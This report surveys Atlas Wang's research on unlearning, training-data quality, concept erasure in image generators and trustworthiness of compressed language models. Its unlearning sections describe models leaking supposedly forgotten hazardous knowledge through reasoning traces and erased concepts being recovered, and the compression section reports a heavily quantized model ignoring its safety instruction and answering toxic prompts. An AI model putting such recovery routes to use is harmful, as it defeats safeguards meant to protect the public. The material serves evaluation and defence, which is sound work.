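# Zhangyang (Atlas) Wang on concept forgetting and the trustworthiness of compressed language models

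## Zhangyang Wang's career and his stated views on unlearning and AI safety

Zhangyang "Atlas" Wang is a machine learning researcher and a tenured associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. Much of his work is on making large neural networks smaller and cheaper to run, and part of it is on how changing a model after training affects its safety. He co-authored Forget-Me-Not, a method for removing a chosen concept from an image generator, and "Decoding Compressed Trust", a study of compressed language models. Because papers like these have many authors, this report credits their findings to the whole team and treats as Wang's views only what he has said under his own name.

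### Career

Wang earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2012 and his doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2016, under Thomas Huang. He taught at Texas A&M from 2017 to 2020, then moved to Austin, where he leads the VITA research group. He was a visiting scholar at Amazon Search in 2021 and 2022, and until 2024 he directed AI research part-time at Picsart, which makes photo and video editing software.

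Wang has been on leave since May 2024 to work full-time in New York as research director of XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, according to UT Austin's *Atlas Wang*. Markets Media's *XTX Markets Creates New Machine Learning Division* (2024) carried the firm's announcement that he would head its new XTY Labs, and the department's profile still described him as on leave in late 2026. The Oden Institute's older *Atlas Wang* is out of date and still has him working part-time for Picsart. He remains a professor and is still named on papers and grants.

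### Terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. A language model uses its weights to predict the next piece of a text. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture is left. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a bit further, on a small dataset or for a narrow aim.

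Compression reduces the memory or computation a trained model needs. Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is called its sparsity. At 50% sparsity, a model with 7 billion weights has 3.5 billion nonzero weights. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-weight model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5.

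Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer uses or reproduces chosen data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In this literature, trustworthiness means performance on tests of safety-related behaviour such as toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. Researchers measure it separately from ability because a model can keep doing well on ability tests while becoming more likely to leak private information.

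### Low dimensionality

Wang connects these subjects through low dimensionality, the idea that a big model has a much simpler structure inside it. The VITA Group website gives his "core research mission" as using, understanding and expanding the role of low dimensionality in machine learning, with effects on both the efficiency and the trustworthiness of large models.

A square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. If 64 underlying directions account for nearly everything the table does (64 is only an illustration), two thin tables of 4,096 by 64 can replace it. Together they hold about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% of the original. The group's work on sparsity, a related kind of simplicity, includes "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can train as well as the full network.

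Someone who finds such a structure can shrink the model, and might also be able to locate the part that holds a concept or a planted behaviour. But a smaller model that keeps its average accuracy may well lose an important but rarely used ability, such as refusing a dangerous request.

Wang's newer UT Austin profile shifts the emphasis to generative AI and "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. The stated goal is structured and modular representations inside oversized models. This looks like his older interest with rules added.

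### What Wang has said about trustworthy AI

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, awarded Wang and his collaborators a grant from its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. In UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, he argues that more and more high-stakes decisions, in areas such as finance, autonomy and logistics, depend on AI systems. He says they therefore need to be reliable, interpretable and verifiable, so that they do not "silently fail under distribution shifts or adversarial conditions". A distribution shift occurs when a model's inputs become unlike its training data, and adversarial conditions are those in which someone is trying to mislead the model.

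Wang treats safety as an engineering problem. He worries that a system will stop working properly without anyone noticing, and the first area he lists is finance, where he now works. He does not discuss regulation, a pause in AI development or loss of human control in the grant notice, which is a poor basis for guessing his views on them.

According to the same notice, he wants to build architectures that combine learning with structured reasoning and formal constraints, so that people can audit, stress-test and govern them through explicit mechanisms "rather than relying solely on empirical performance", which in practice means test scores. This ambition is a little odd given that Forget-Me-Not and "Decoding Compressed Trust" rely on tests themselves, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. A benchmark covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a proven constraint would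 cover the rest.

### Unlearning the reasoning as well as the answer

Schmidt Sciences is funding a project titled "Unlearning Sensitive Knowledge in Reasoning Models: From Final Answers to Reasoning Traces". Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads it, together with Wang and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before answering. Unlearning can remove sensitive knowledge from the answer while leaving the trace unchanged.

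Suppose a clinic wants a model to forget that a patient called Ilse Marten takes lithium. After unlearning, someone asks which drug she is on, and the model answers that it has no information about her. But the reasoning trace before that answer contains the sentence "Marten has been on lithium since March, so this is about her mood stabiliser." A test that grades only answers would count this as a success.

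Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, measured how often this happens. (The first author is Changsheng Wang. Atlas Wang is not among the authors, though Liu is.) They started from a standard method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_o}(x)\|^2$$

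Here M(x) is the model's internal representation of a text x at one layer. The first term pushes the representations of texts in the forget set D_f towards a scaled random vector c·u, which turns them into noise. The second term keeps the representations of texts in the retain set D_r close to those of the original model. γ sets the balance between the two terms.

The team tested the unlearning method RMU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the final answers fell to about 31% in both models, not far above guessing. The team then had another model, o3-mini, check the reasoning traces for relevant facts, eliminated options or hints at the right answer. Such information still appeared in 19.7% of traces from the 8-billion-parameter model and 31.2% from the 14-billion-parameter model. Forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning section barely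 helped.

Their own method applies the same scrambling to reasoning traces that the model generates from the forget texts, and adds a term that protects the model's representations of worked mathematics problems. The share of leaking traces fell to 1.0% and 0%. Without the protective term, the smaller model scored zero on all three tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, but with it the average was 52.6%, against 52.7% before unlearning.

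The method looked less like a solution after other researchers read the traces. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026; this Wang is Wendy Hui Wang of the Stevens Institute of Technology) tested it on a different benchmark, *R-TOFU* (2025). The benchmark has 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors, according to *STaR* (2026), and researchers choose 1%, 5% or 10% of the data for the model to forget. The model's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors. In one case, the trace degenerated into fragments and line breaks and never ended, and the model gave no answer.

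The two results are compatible. Changsheng Wang and colleagues tested reasoning on mathematics and science problems outside the forgotten subject. They also counted traces with irrelevant content as clean, so nonsense could pass. Because the benchmarks differ, the collapse rate on invented authors may not apply to hazardous knowledge. Still, a leak rate of zero means much less if the model has stopped producing readable text.

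Maccoby and Wang's method leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning trace sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts the text off, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets it continue. On R-TOFU, no final answer leaked, scores for clean traces ranged from 0.977 to 1.000, and there was no collapse. General usefulness stayed within 0.016 of the original model's 0.787. However, the knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who holds the weights can run it without the classifier. Maccoby and Wang themselves call the method a mitigation at the time of use and distinguish it from deletion.

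*CiPO* (2026) also warns that training models to refuse consistently can reveal to an adversary what the developer removed. Maccoby and Wang's system fits this pattern, since it refused every direct question about a forgotten author. Unlearning is also hard to test. The R-TOFU experiments showed that settings which make a model skip or shorten its reasoning can bring forgotten content back, so one clean run under one setting is weak evidence that the content is gone.

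### The "brain rot" study

Besides unlearning, which tries to remove something from a finished model, Wang has worked on the quality of training data. In October 2025, he told a reporter for Nature's *Too much social media gives AI chatbots 'brain rot'* that data scientists usually ask that text be grammatical and understandable, but that those criteria fail to capture differences in the quality of the content. The article was about *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Wang is one of the study's eight authors and, according to its list of contributions, came up with the original idea.

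The team took four language models, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a post was junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, a post was junk if GPT-4o-mini classified it as sensational or superficial; human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The team then gave every model the same short round of instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses).

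Junk lowered scores for reasoning and for handling long texts by an average of more than 0.3 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' scores by their spread. This is a rough estimate because it covers only four models. The paper's 2026 revision makes the result easier to judge by adding two comparisons for Llama 3 8B, one with C4, a standard collection of cleaned web text, and one with randomly chosen tweets.

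| Further training on | School science questions, with written reasoning (%) | Long-text tasks (%) | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts do the most harm in every column. However, training on clean web text alone lowers the model's score on the science questions by 10.6 points, about half of the 20-point drop from junk, so a good part of that damage comes from the extra training. Random tweets account for most of the harm on long texts and on safety, so a developer who scraped Twitter/X without any selection would already have much of the problem.

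The safety result also depends on the definition of junk and the model. When the team separated the two parts of the first definition, shortness raised Llama's risk score by 28.6 points and popularity raised it by only 6.4, although popularity damaged reasoning more. Under the second definition, the junk and control scores were almost equal, at 84.4 and 83.8. In Qwen2.5 7B, even the first definition barely affected safety (44.4 against 43.2).

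Press coverage emphasized personality changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Just like humans, AI can get 'brain rot' from low-quality text*, reported higher rates of psychopathy and narcissism. On the questionnaire the team used, only Llama's psychopathy score rose sharply, from 2.2 to 75.7, and it also reached 39.7 after training on the control posts. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

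Models trained on junk tended to answer without writing out any steps. The shortness of the text explains some but not all of this. Among the wrong answers from a model trained on posts chosen only for being short, 29.8% contained no reasoning, compared with 74.8% for the model trained on posts that were both short and popular.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own answers made it less accurate. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as often as the original model, but the stronger model was supplying some of the logic and facts. More instruction tuning, on up to 50,000 examples and 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, worked better than training on more clean text, but the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. Training on clean text instead of junk would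 probably have caused some of that gap too.

On the project page for the first version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Xing and colleagues called the choice of data for further training a "training-time safety problem" and wrote that data quality "is a causal driver" of decline. In the revised abstract, they wrote that the social effects of data "could be" a causal driver, and they retitled the work as a pilot study on Twitter/X. The milder wording is better, given the added comparisons.

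## How to make an image generator forget a concept

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, so they pick up celebrities' faces, company logos and artists' styles. Concept forgetting, which most researchers call concept erasure, is a form of machine unlearning that stops a generator from producing the usual picture for a word or idea.

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that could make an image generator forget some concepts in about 30 seconds. A revised version appeared in 2024 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The code comes from SHI Labs, the research group of Humphrey Shi, the last author. The Wang named in the citation is Kai Wang, the second author; Zhangyang Wang is the fourth of five.

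### What the team means by forgetting

Zhang and colleagues define concept forgetting as weakening the correlation between a concept and the picture people expect from it. They do not specify what should appear instead. When they suppressed the name in the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk", the model generated a different man, which they call the model's "natural fallback".

Two other methods from the same year give more control over the result. Kumari and colleagues train the model to draw a substitute that the user chooses, usually a broader category, so the prompt "a grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat. ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues, trains the model to steer away from the concept. Zhang and colleagues object that it is hard to find a good substitute for an abstract concept, and that steering away can change the rest of the picture.

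Their example is the French horn. Kumari and colleagues' method, with "instrument" as the substitute, turned the horn into something like a violin, because Stable Diffusion, the open image generator they all used, mostly draws violins for "instrument". ESD spoiled the violins as well as the horn. Forget-Me-Not removed the horn and left the violins recognisable. This is a single example that the team chose, but it shows how much a bad substitute can matter.

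Without a chosen replacement for the forgotten concept, nobody knows in advance what will appear instead. When the team made Stable Diffusion forget "naked", one picture of a naked man became a picture of a group of smiling women.

### How the method works

The network that removes noise in Stable Diffusion has 16 cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the picture. In each of these layers, every region of the unfinished image has a score for every token in the prompt. The score says how much the region draws on that token. The layer then updates the image features h:

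$$h' = h + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q comes from the image, K and V come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors that the layer compares. The softmax turns the raw comparisons into scores that add up to 1 for each region. These scores form the attention map A, with one row per region and one column per token.

To forget a concept, the user collects a few pictures of it, real or generated, and a prompt that names it, and marks the tokens that make up the name. At each training step, the program picks one of the pictures, adds a random amount of noise and runs the network on it with the prompt. It then reads the attention maps and computes the "attention re-steering" loss, which is the sum of the squared scores in the marked columns i to j:

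$$L_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{r}\;\sum_{k=i}^{j}A_{rk}^{2}$$

Finally, it adjusts the network's weights to make this sum smaller, and starts again with another picture.

If an image has three regions whose scores for a one-token name are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62. If training lowers the scores to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.06. Because the loss squares each score, training pushes hardest on the regions that draw most heavily on the name, such as the face in a portrait. Each region's scores must still add up to 1, so the first region now gives 0.8 of its attention to the rest of the prompt, up from 0.4.

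The attention re-steering loss has no term that protects other concepts, so when it is used alone, the main safeguard is to stop training early. RMU, the method for language models in the previous section, does have a protective term. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a removal term plus a protective term as the general pattern for fine-tuning methods.

The team's second loss gives the model a picture to aim for. The program first generates an image x₀ of the concept, then generates it again with the attention to the concept set to zero, which gives a matching image x̃₀ without it. During training, the network sees a noisy version of x₀ and predicts the noise. From that prediction, the program estimates the clean picture and compares it with x̃₀:

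$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}},\qquad L_{\text{vis}}=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}_0,\tilde{x}_0)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image, ε_θ is the predicted noise, ᾱ_t sets how much of the original picture remains at step t, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The two images share much of their minor structure, so this "visual denoising" loss concentrates on the part that has to change. Unlike the attention loss, it requires the user to generate pairs of images first. Either loss works alone, and the user can also combine them.

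Some concepts, such as the style of a particular picture, have no name. For these, the team adds an optional step called concept inversion, which applies an earlier technique, textual inversion, to example images to find a vector that can be used in the prompt like a word. The rest of the procedure then treats this vector as the concept's name.

### Choices and failures

The user has to decide which weights to train. Zhang and colleagues compared tuning the whole denoising network with tuning only its cross-attention layers. Both methods could make the model forget a concept, but when the whole network was tuned, the model lost its general ability to draw after fewer steps. With broccoli as the target, it collapsed before it had forgotten the concept. These runs lasted up to 350 steps for broccoli and 550 for Van Gogh's style, so the 30-second figure, which is based on 35 steps, is a best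 case.

Concept inversion had mixed results. For Elon Musk, it kept more of the original poses and details than the plain name did. For "airplane", the plain word worked but the inverted vector failed. Zhang and colleagues suggested in the preprint that suppressing attention to those particular vectors quickly breaks the model, but they did not test this.

The team also admits that the method struggles with abstract concepts and may need settings tuned by hand for each concept. That tuning would be hard for a company with 500 names to remove, because someone would have to inspect the pictures and adjust the number of steps for each name.

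A more unusual use is concept correction, the team's term for making a model forget one meaning of a prompt so that it draws others. Stable Diffusion draws Daniel Craig for "James Bond" because he dominates the training pictures, and once it has forgotten him, it draws other Bonds. The prompt "a photo of mango" tends to produce dogs because Mango is a popular pet name. Telling the model to avoid dogs or animals did not help, but making it forget the link between the prompt and pets led it to draw the fruit.

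### What the Memorization Score measures

The team introduced the Memorization Score to measure forgetting. To test whether a model has forgotten Van Gogh, for example, the team takes a small set of pictures in his style and uses textual inversion to find the text vector that best matches them, once with the original model and once with the altered one. Each model's score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector for the words "Van Gogh", where 1 means they point in the same direction. A lower score for the altered model means that it associates the pictures less closely with the name.

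The team also reports a CLIP score, for which a separate model, CLIP, rates how well a generated picture fits its prompt.

| Concept | Memorization Score, before and after | Fall | CLIP score, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 → 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.274 → 0.233 | 0.041 |
| Apple | 0.696 → 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.267 → 0.258 | 0.009 |
| Google | 0.940 → 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.216 → 0.209 | 0.007 |
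| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 → 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.304 → 0.269 | 0.035 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 → 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.308 → 0.285 | 0.023 |
| Zebra | 0.972 → 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.312 → 0.310 | 0.002 |
| Horse | 0.877 → 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.275 → 0.266 | 0.009 |

Every score falls, and Van Gogh's falls furthest on both measures. The zebra's Memorization Score falls by 0.073, but its CLIP score hardly changes, so by that measure the new pictures match the word "zebra" about as well as the old ones did.

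These falls are hard to translate into an amount of forgetting, because the Memorization Score has no threshold below which a concept counts as forgotten, and its level differs a lot between concepts. The unaltered model scores 0.696 on "apple", lower than the altered models score on Musk, Mickey Mouse, zebras, Google or horses. The CLIP score should fall, but not too far, because a model that has forgotten corgis should still draw a dog. The team does not say how large a fall would be too large. According to the preprint, each Memorization Score is an average over five runs, because inversion has a random element, but the table does not show how much the runs varied.

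The table also has no scores for concepts the model was supposed to keep, or for Kumari and colleagues' method and ESD, which the team compares with its own method only through sample pictures. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could recover a forgotten concept, even though they had dismissed a simpler method, deleting the word from the model's vocabulary, on the grounds that the concept remained recoverable. A lower Memorization Score shows that the link between name and picture has weakened, which fits the team's definition of forgetting, but a model could meet that definition and still be able to draw the concept.

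The claim about side effects became milder between versions, from removal "without impairing its ability to generate other content" in the 2023 abstract to "without significantly impairing" in the 2024 one. The later wording fits the evidence in both papers better, because the preprint already reported small changes in pose and style in pictures of Bill Gates and of "man" after the model forgot Elon Musk and Taylor Swift.

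### Results in later benchmarks

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, ran a much larger test. This is a different team, although the paper's last author, Sijia Liu, now leads the Schmidt Sciences project with Wang. The team trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles, applied nine forgetting methods, and used a classifier to label the output. The table gives percentages for four of the methods. Some of the researchers who built the benchmark also helped develop SalUn.

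| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 350 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 734 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 6,163 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 667 |

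Forget-Me-Not removed most styles, but afterwards the model drew fewer than half of the objects recognisably. When the method was used to remove objects, most other content survived, but the model still drew the target more than half the time. At 350 seconds, it was the second fastest of the nine methods, though still much slower than 30 seconds. SalUn's scores suggest that a method doesn't have to sacrifice so much.

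Forget-Me-Not did better on narrow targets, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, where the model should still draw dogs in other styles and other subjects in Van Gogh's style. It removed 45.4% of these combinations but kept the same style for other objects 68.7% of the time, the best result of the nine methods. ESD removed 91.4% but kept the style 4.9% of the time.

The results were worse in a later benchmark, *EMMA*, in which Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts. They ran Forget-Me-Not on Stable Diffusion v2.1 and the other methods on v1.4, so the fair comparison is with the untouched v2.1. For everyday objects, the target was missing from 7.3% of pictures before forgetting and 5.8% after, so the method failed to remove the target. The share of other objects drawn correctly fell from 92.9% to 75.0%. For celebrities, the target was missing from 9.5% of pictures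 before forgetting and 22.0% after.

The method did more damage to the artistic styles it should have kept than to the one it was meant to remove. The share of pictures in which the target style was recognisable fell from 52.5% to 23.8%, while the share for other styles fell from 53.0% to 17.2%.

Ren and colleagues rate Forget-Me-Not more favorably. In their tests, it did well on specific concepts (including celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and styles) and less well on general ones (harmful content and nudity). The weakness on nudity is unsurprising, since Forget-Me-Not's own demonstration used one prompt and eight training pictures, and real prompts for such content are much more varied.

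The disagreement over objects and celebrities may be due to settings. Ren and colleagues tried only five concepts per category, and they tuned the learning rate and number of steps for any method that came without them, which would help a method that needs tuning by hand. If that is the explanation, Forget-Me-Not can work, but a user who runs it on a long list of concepts without checking each one should expect results closer to EMMA's.

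Other methods also have drawbacks. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods, not including Forget-Me-Not, on 33 concepts and found that none was best at everything. The original model drew the target concept in 64.9% of pictures. Kumari and colleagues' method reduced this to 30.1% and ESD to 14.3%, but ESD also cut the model's success with closely related words from 59.2% to 26.0%, while Kumari and colleagues' method left it at 52.8%. After forgetting Pikachu, which is yellow, the ESD model drew a banana in 20% of the pictures that should have had one, down from 80%.

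### Concept erasure in 2025 and 2026

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the field into fine-tuning, closed-form and inference-time methods. Forget-Me-Not, ESD and the method of Kumari and colleagues all use fine-tuning. Closed-form methods calculate the new weights from a formula, without a training loop. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation, so anyone with a copy of an open model can switch them off.

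Forget-Me-Not is no longer unusually fast now that closed-form editing methods exist. The method in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) removes 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. Tests have grown too, and the experiments in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) pair 100 concepts to erase with 100 to keep. Interference between edits is a problem for anyone who receives removal requests over time. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues erased six styles one after another, some of the early ones began to return as they erased later ones.

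Researchers still do not agree on how to compare methods. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, describe evaluation as fragmented and offer a shared software library with twelve methods and nine measures. Forget-Me-Not is not among the twelve. Almost everything in the library runs on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022, and the main experiments on interference between edits use it too, so good results may not carry over to the generators people use now. By contrast, the main tests in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) use the newer SDXL-Turbo, and they include churches and parachutes because other researchers had found them hard to erase.

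In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that avoids a concept from one that can no longer draw it, and they found that erased concepts can often be recovered. They did not test Forget-Me-Not, but it weakens the link between a word and its picture, which sounds more like avoidance.

More thorough removal does more damage to unrelated concepts. After erasure with UCE, a closed-form method that Lu and colleagues class as avoidance, the model drew unrelated concepts correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 52.2% after gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Newer papers at least measure both removal and its effect on other content. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), whose method also works through attention, tests whether the concept is gone, whether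 other content survives and whether the erasure holds up under attack. Forget-Me-Not's published scores cover only whether the concept is gone.

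## How to compress a language model without losing trustworthiness

Someone who needs a language model that fits on an ordinary graphics card can use a small model trained from scratch or shrink a bigger one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB and one with 13 billion takes 26 GB. At 8 bits per weight, the larger model takes 13 GB, slightly less than the small one at 16 bits, and at 4 bits it takes 6.5 GB. Pruning half of its weights and keeping the rest at 16 bits also leaves about 13 GB, plus a record of which weights remain.

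Compressing a language model takes much less computing time than training one. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) report that training the two smallest Llama 2 models took around half a million GPU hours, whereas quantizing a 13-billion-weight model to 4 bits takes half an hour on one GPU. They studied how compression affects a model's trustworthiness. They presented the work at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and Wang is the fourteenth of its 15 authors.

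### Five compression methods

The team compared three pruning methods and two quantization methods, none of which retrains the model.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. The team used a 2:4 pattern, which sets two weights to zero in every block of four, because some graphics processors can run models pruned this way faster. In a block with the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, magnitude pruning keeps 0.9 and 0.4.

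Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also considers the strength of the inputs. It gives the weight from input j to output i the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

where ‖X_j‖ measures how strong input j is across a sample of text. If all four inputs are equally strong, Wanda makes the same choice as magnitude pruning. If the second is ten times stronger than the others, the scores become 0.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.05, so Wanda keeps 0.9 and −0.1. With inputs of 1, 10, 1 and 1, the original block outputs 0.35. Wanda's version outputs −0.1 and the magnitude version 1.3, which is about twice as far off.

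SparseGPT, the third pruning method, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the ones it removes.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. For N bits, the distance between the points is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the values a weight can be rounded to are about 0.006 apart at 8 bits, 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.2 apart at 3 bits. A weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.4 at 3. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and compensates for rounding errors as it goes. AWQ uses the signals passing through the model to find the most important weights, then rescales them so that rounding does less damage.

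Every method except magnitude pruning needs calibration data, in this case 128 text samples from which the program estimates how the model behaves in use.

### What the team measured

The team tested three models with 13 billion weights each. Meta trained Llama 2, a base model, only to predict text, and trained Llama 2 Chat further on instructions and human feedback. Vicuna was built on the first Llama, with further training on instructions only. The team measured benign performance with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 tasks, and trustworthiness with DecodingTrust, an existing benchmark with eight dimensions. It put all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

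| Dimension | Test |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Does the model agree with biased statements? |
| Toxicity | Does it write abusive text when a prompt invites it? |
| Privacy | Does it reveal email addresses from its training data, or personal details from earlier in a conversation? |
| Fairness | Do its predictions of people's income treat men and women alike? |
| Ethics | Does it recognise immoral actions, even when the prompt adds an excuse? |
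| Adversarial robustness | Does it still answer correctly after someone changes words to mislead it? |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | Can it handle unusual writing styles and events after its training? |
| Robustness to misleading examples | Does it still answer correctly when the examples in the prompt are deceptive? |

The team also recorded refusal rates, where a refusal can be any answer outside the expected options, even a garbled one. A refusal counts as wrong in the adversarial robustness test, as safe in the privacy test and as correctly recognising an immoral action in the ethics test, so a model can gain or lose points just by answering less often.

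### Results at 8, 4 and 3 bits

At 8 bits, the 13-billion-weight models lost less than 3 points on every measure. Pruning them to about the same size lowered their scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions, which varied by model.

The smaller models trained from scratch trailed the 13-billion-weight versions on MMLU, ethics and misleading examples, but beat them by more than 5 points on three or four dimensions. Fairness was one of these in all three model families. An 8-bit model has the larger model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so it isn't necessarily the better choice.

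The team then compressed Llama 2 Chat further. At 4 bits it lost no more than 5 points on any dimension, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. At 3 bits with GPTQ, it lost about 50 points on toxicity and 30 on unfamiliar inputs, but only about 8 on MMLU. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the much larger losses on toxicity and unfamiliar inputs. The model did better with AWQ at 3 bits, losing 3 points on MMLU and about 10 on fairness, its worst dimension.

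Hong and colleagues think the 3-bit GPTQ model had stopped following instructions. Its system prompt included an instruction to avoid toxic content, but the model responded to about 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the less compressed versions responded to between 10% and 60%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn requests from 1 to 10, the original model scored 7.00, and the GPTQ versions scored 6.55 at 4 bits and 2.89 at 3 bits. The 3-bit AWQ model still scored 6.42.

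The explanation fits both failures, but they are not equally serious. On unfamiliar inputs, the model often wrote nothing, or wrote "neg" where the test expected "negative". Some of the 30 lost points may therefore come from answers that were right but badly formatted.

### How reliable the gains are

The ethics gain came mainly from prompts that add an excuse to an immoral action, such as "But it was accidental." On plain questions without examples, quantization made the model worse at recognising immoral actions. The paper's appendix also contradicts itself about 3-bit models under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training. It describes these models as worse at recognising immoral actions in one place and better in another.

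The 8-bit model's fairness score improved because the model refused more than half of the questions, at about the same rate for men and women. That is fair in a sense, but useless for predicting income. The 4-bit model's gain is more convincing because that model became fairer without refusing more often than the original.

The choice of calibration data is a bigger problem for the advice to use 4 bits. The team repeated the 4-bit and 3-bit experiments with three random samples of calibration text. With GPTQ at 4 bits, scores for fairness, ethics and misleading examples varied by more than 5 points. The team considers a drop of up to 5 points acceptable, so a developer could use the same method with a different sample and get a model that fails that standard. At 3 bits, the variation reached 15 points.

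Some losses also don't show up in the dimension scores. Both quantization methods made Llama 2 Chat agree with stereotypes more often under an ordinary, helpful system prompt. With AWQ at low bit widths, the model leaked about 10% more personal information from conversations, although it became better at recognising sensitive words and events.

### The team's advice as a procedure

1. Start with a dense model that already does well on the dimensions that matter for the job, since an 8-bit or 4-bit version will largely share its strengths and weaknesses.
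2. Quantize it instead of pruning it.
3. Stop at 4 bits unless there is a strong reason to go further.
4. Run the full set of trustworthiness tests on the finished model before deploying it, especially if it is heavily compressed and the calibration data was a random sample. Compare several versions if possible. Among the three 3-bit AWQ versions the team made, none was best at everything.

Given the 8-bit fairness result, it would be sensible to record refusal rates in the last step too.

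### Results on newer models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* tested models from 2023, but its finding that quantization preserves trustworthiness better than pruning has held up. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark, TrustLLM, and averaged scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2 before compression, 55.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and 52.0 after 2:4 pruning with Wanda. The same pruning cut Llama 3.1 8B's robustness score from 71.6 to 47.3 and its ethics score from 81.3 to 59.6. Its fairness score doubled from 36.0 to 72.0, so the average fell by only about 4 points.

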